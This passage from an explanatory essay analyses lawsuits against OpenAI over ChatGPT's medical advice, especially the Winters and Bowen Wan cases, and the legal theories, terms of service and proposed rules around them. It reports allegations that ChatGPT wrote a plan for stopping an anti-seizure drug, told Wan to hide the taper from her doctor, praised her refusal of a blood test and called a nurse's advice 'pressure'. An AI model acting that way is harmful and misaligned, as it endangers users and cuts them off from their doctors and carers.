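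Besides money, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health and similar products until independent auditors find them safe. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT five months before he sued, so destroying it would protect few current users. Ending conversations could be dangerous, since it would have left Winters on the floor on 10 June without help unless the last message told him to call an ambulance.

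The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued over medical advice from ChatGPT before Winters did. In May, they alleged that it had recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug, on the day of his fatal overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

### The death of Bowen Wan

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death. Wan had severe epilepsy and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. Amazon told her in November 2025 that it would eliminate her job, and she feared the drug was affecting her speech and concentration in interviews.

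In January she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose. It first recommended medical supervision, then allegedly wrote a plan for her to stop completely in about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. The complaint alleges that it told her to hide the reduction at a doctor's appointment on 29 January and praised her for refusing a blood test. NewsX's *ChatGPT Advised Woman To Stop Taking Medication, She Died* reports that ChatGPT allegedly called 15 February a feasible target date on 2 February, and that two days later it was allegedly targeting the 9th or 10th.

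Wan described confusion, missing time and, on 9 February, a seizure. She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after her death found her lamotrigine level at about a fifth of the bottom of the usual range, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

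ChatGPT's replies are better documented here than in Winters's case because *The New York Times* reviewed Wan's chat history. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. According to 105.5 The Dove's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors but mostly did not. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told *The New York Times* that taking her off a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*.

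The cause of her death is less certain. Sudden unexpected death can also occur in people with epilepsy who take their medicine as prescribed. The low drug level and the seizure three days earlier make the reduction a plausible cause, but they don't establish whether it caused her death or whether OpenAI is responsible.

OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older model, which it withdrew from ChatGPT the day after she died. It said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. That may well be true, but the published triage tests can't confirm it for cases like these, because most score a single reply. Winters and Wan both initially got the standard advice to involve a professional, but that advice faded as the conversations went on. Their use was also far from typical. Wan sent 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about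 360 a day.

No court had ruled on the Wan family's allegations when City News Service reported on them. On 1 December, Tanatarova still described the claims in both suits as allegations.

### Whether tailored advice is the practice of medicine

California forbids practising medicine without a physician's certificate. A medical encyclopaedia can list the causes of dizziness without breaking that law, because every reader gets the same text. According to the complaint, ChatGPT interpreted Winters's blood pressure readings, named a condition, told him when to take hydroxyzine and approved a combination of two antidepressants. This is much closer to what a doctor does in a consultation.

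OpenAI can reply that its software produced text and that Winters decided to apply it to himself. It can also point out that his theory would make good advice illegal too, because a breach of a licensing law depends on whether the adviser has a licence, regardless of the quality of the advice. If naming a likely cause and suggesting a remedy counts as practising medicine, then ChatGPT breaks the law when it correctly tells someone that a runny nose is probably a cold.

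Winters has a practical reason to use the licensing law anyway. Under California's evidence rules, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

- the defendant broke a statute
- the violation caused the injury
- the statute exists to prevent injuries of that kind
- the victim belongs to the group it protects

OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken due care, whereas normally Winters would have to prove that it had not.

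His lawyers rely on a second California law, which took effect in January 2026. It bars AI systems from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. This argument looks weak because Winters was injured in July 2025, before the law applied, and because the complaint mainly describes a confident clinical tone, which is different from claiming to be a licensed person. The law would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Smith".

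In an earlier suit, plaintiffs made a similar argument about mental health, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called that claim unconventional and the case's theories untested. A court can avoid deciding what counts as medicine by turning to ordinary negligence and considering only whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

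A company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. Under this rule, called strict liability, Winters would not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. According to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), the "product" label matters because a well-developed and sometimes highly punitive body of law applies to products, but much less clearly to services or speech.

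Courts have usually hesitated to treat software as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes them as increasingly willing to do so, citing a federal decision in Florida in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. That decision does not bind a state court in California. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing, in a case over a mass shooting, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

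Medical advice is a hard case because Winters was hurt by a series of sentences. His lawyers therefore focus on ChatGPT's design, blaming the memory that stored his symptoms and religious beliefs, the flattering replies, and the follow-up questions that kept him talking. If a court accepts this approach, it can treat ChatGPT as a product without treating every wrong sentence as a defect.

California law then treats a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. On the first test, the notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes helps OpenAI, though perhaps not much, since few people would read "mistakes" as a warning that ChatGPT might talk them out of going to hospital. On the second, evidence of benefit helps OpenAI, including survey results like Gallup's 22%.

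Wan's parents argue that a safer design was available. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users could not override. Its guidance on regulated medical advice had lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison is effective but proves less than it seems to, because software can recognise a copied song lyric more easily than it can distinguish explaining a drug from advising someone to stop it. However, a day-by-day schedule for taking a named patient off an anti-seizure drug is clearly advice.

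One court may hear many of these arguments. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 product liability cases about ChatGPT and recommended San Francisco as the site. Winters and Wan's parents sued later, and IBTimes UK reports that the Wan case joins the coordinated claims. Lawyers who asked for the coordination told the court that it had few appeal decisions to guide it, so the first rulings could influence all the other cases.

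### What the terms of service can exclude

Under OpenAI's terms, people use ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk" and agree not to rely on them as a substitute for professional advice. Most ChatGPT users among the 15.2% of Insuranceopedia's respondents who acted on AI medical advice without a doctor have therefore probably broken those terms.

The terms support OpenAI's argument that users accepted the risk, and they are evidence that it warned them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that disclaimers can work but eventually "give out", because "the chatbot's own statements and actions belie any disclaimer". Winters accepted a general warning when he signed up, but hundreds of later messages about his own symptoms could weaken its effect. Under California law, a contract also cannot excuse a company from its own fraud or violation of law, so the terms would help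 OpenAI much less if a court found that it had practised medicine illegally.

OpenAI's rules changed after Winters's embolism. His lawyers say that the company used to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others, and that in October 2025 it also prohibited them from using it to get personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. About ten weeks later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which has access to users' medical records. Many users won't see a difference between explaining someone's test results and advising them, and a jury may not either, though OpenAI can argue that there is one.

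### How far the user's own choice counts

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that, in an earlier case, OpenAI said a California teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his suicide. The company could make a similar argument about Winters, an educated adult who ignored people at his church when they urged him to go to hospital. Wan kept her plan from her doctors and refused a test that might have revealed it.

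Such choices don't necessarily defeat a claim, because California juries can divide responsibility between the parties. If a jury set damages at $1 million and found Winters 40% at fault, he would receive $600,000.

The plaintiffs answer that the chatbot shaped these choices. After the embolism, Winters's wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to attend the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended, and ChatGPT allegedly described her advice as "pressure". Wan allegedly hid her plan at ChatGPT's suggestion. The plaintiffs' argument seems right, because a company has a weak claim that a person should have listened to others if its own product was telling that person not to. But the argument depends on long, intense conversations like theirs. Someone who asks one question about a sore throat, gets a reasonable answer and stays at home has made an ordinary choice, even if it turns out badly.

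### Rules in force and proposed

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and federal law defines a device largely by what its maker intends it to do. Software can count as a device if the company intends it to diagnose or treat disease. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for either, which warns patients and also helps the company argue that the product is not a medical device. Winters's lawyers want safety checks before release, as with medical devices. In *AI in Health Care*, an alert on the case, the law firm ArentFox Schiff lists pending federal guidance and state enforcement among the signs of rising legal risk.

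States have acted first. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Consumer protection law fits these cases because it focuses on whether a company misled people, so a state can win without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular patient's injury.

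Utah published a draft bill in November that deals with medicine more directly. Tanatarova reports that it would require patients to be told when certain AI systems are used in their care, and would set out when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are legally responsible for harm from AI errors. This would make the law clearer, since courts now have to stretch older laws to cover AI errors. But a bill about AI in medical care might do little for people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom at home and never seek medical care.

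### Whether to suspend health chatbots

The first argument for suspending health chatbots is that companies should have to prove their products are safe before releasing them. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, while OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to American adults two days after Winters sued. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI has not changed its business practices and still puts speed ahead of safety. With 300 million people asking health questions each week, even a one-in-a-million rate of serious harm would mean 300 people harmed a week. Many of them would not recognise the bad advice, and their doctors might never learn where it came from.

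The same multiplication applies to the benefits. If one user in 100,000 went to hospital in time because of a chatbot, that would be 3,000 people a week. A suspension would also do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, such as those who turn to AI because they can't pay for a visit or find a provider. It wouldn't get them appointments, and most would probably use a search engine instead, which did no better in the Oxford trial at helping people choose the right level of care. Pusateri makes a version of this argument when he warns against obstructing access to useful tools.

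Suspending ChatGPT Health alone would achieve little for either side. Winters's embolism occurred before the product existed, Wan's conversations were with GPT-4o, and early testers held most of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. Banning all answers about diagnosis and treatment would have a larger effect, but it would remove useful answers along with dangerous ones.

The argument about access is a strong objection to a ban that broad, but it is a poor defence of what happened to Winters and Wan, because both could reach a doctor. Winters had seen several and was married to a nurse, and Wan had a neurologist and an appointment in the middle of her taper. A chatbot could have kept sending them back to those people without taking any help away from patients who have no doctor.

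Narrower rules could therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes with fewer drawbacks. One would stop chatbots from writing plans to come off prescription drugs without the prescriber's involvement. Even that rule could endanger someone who has lost their insurance, is running out of lamotrigine and asks for a schedule to come off it gradually, because stopping suddenly can trigger seizures. Instead of only refusing, the chatbot would need to help them reach a pharmacist or get an emergency supply.
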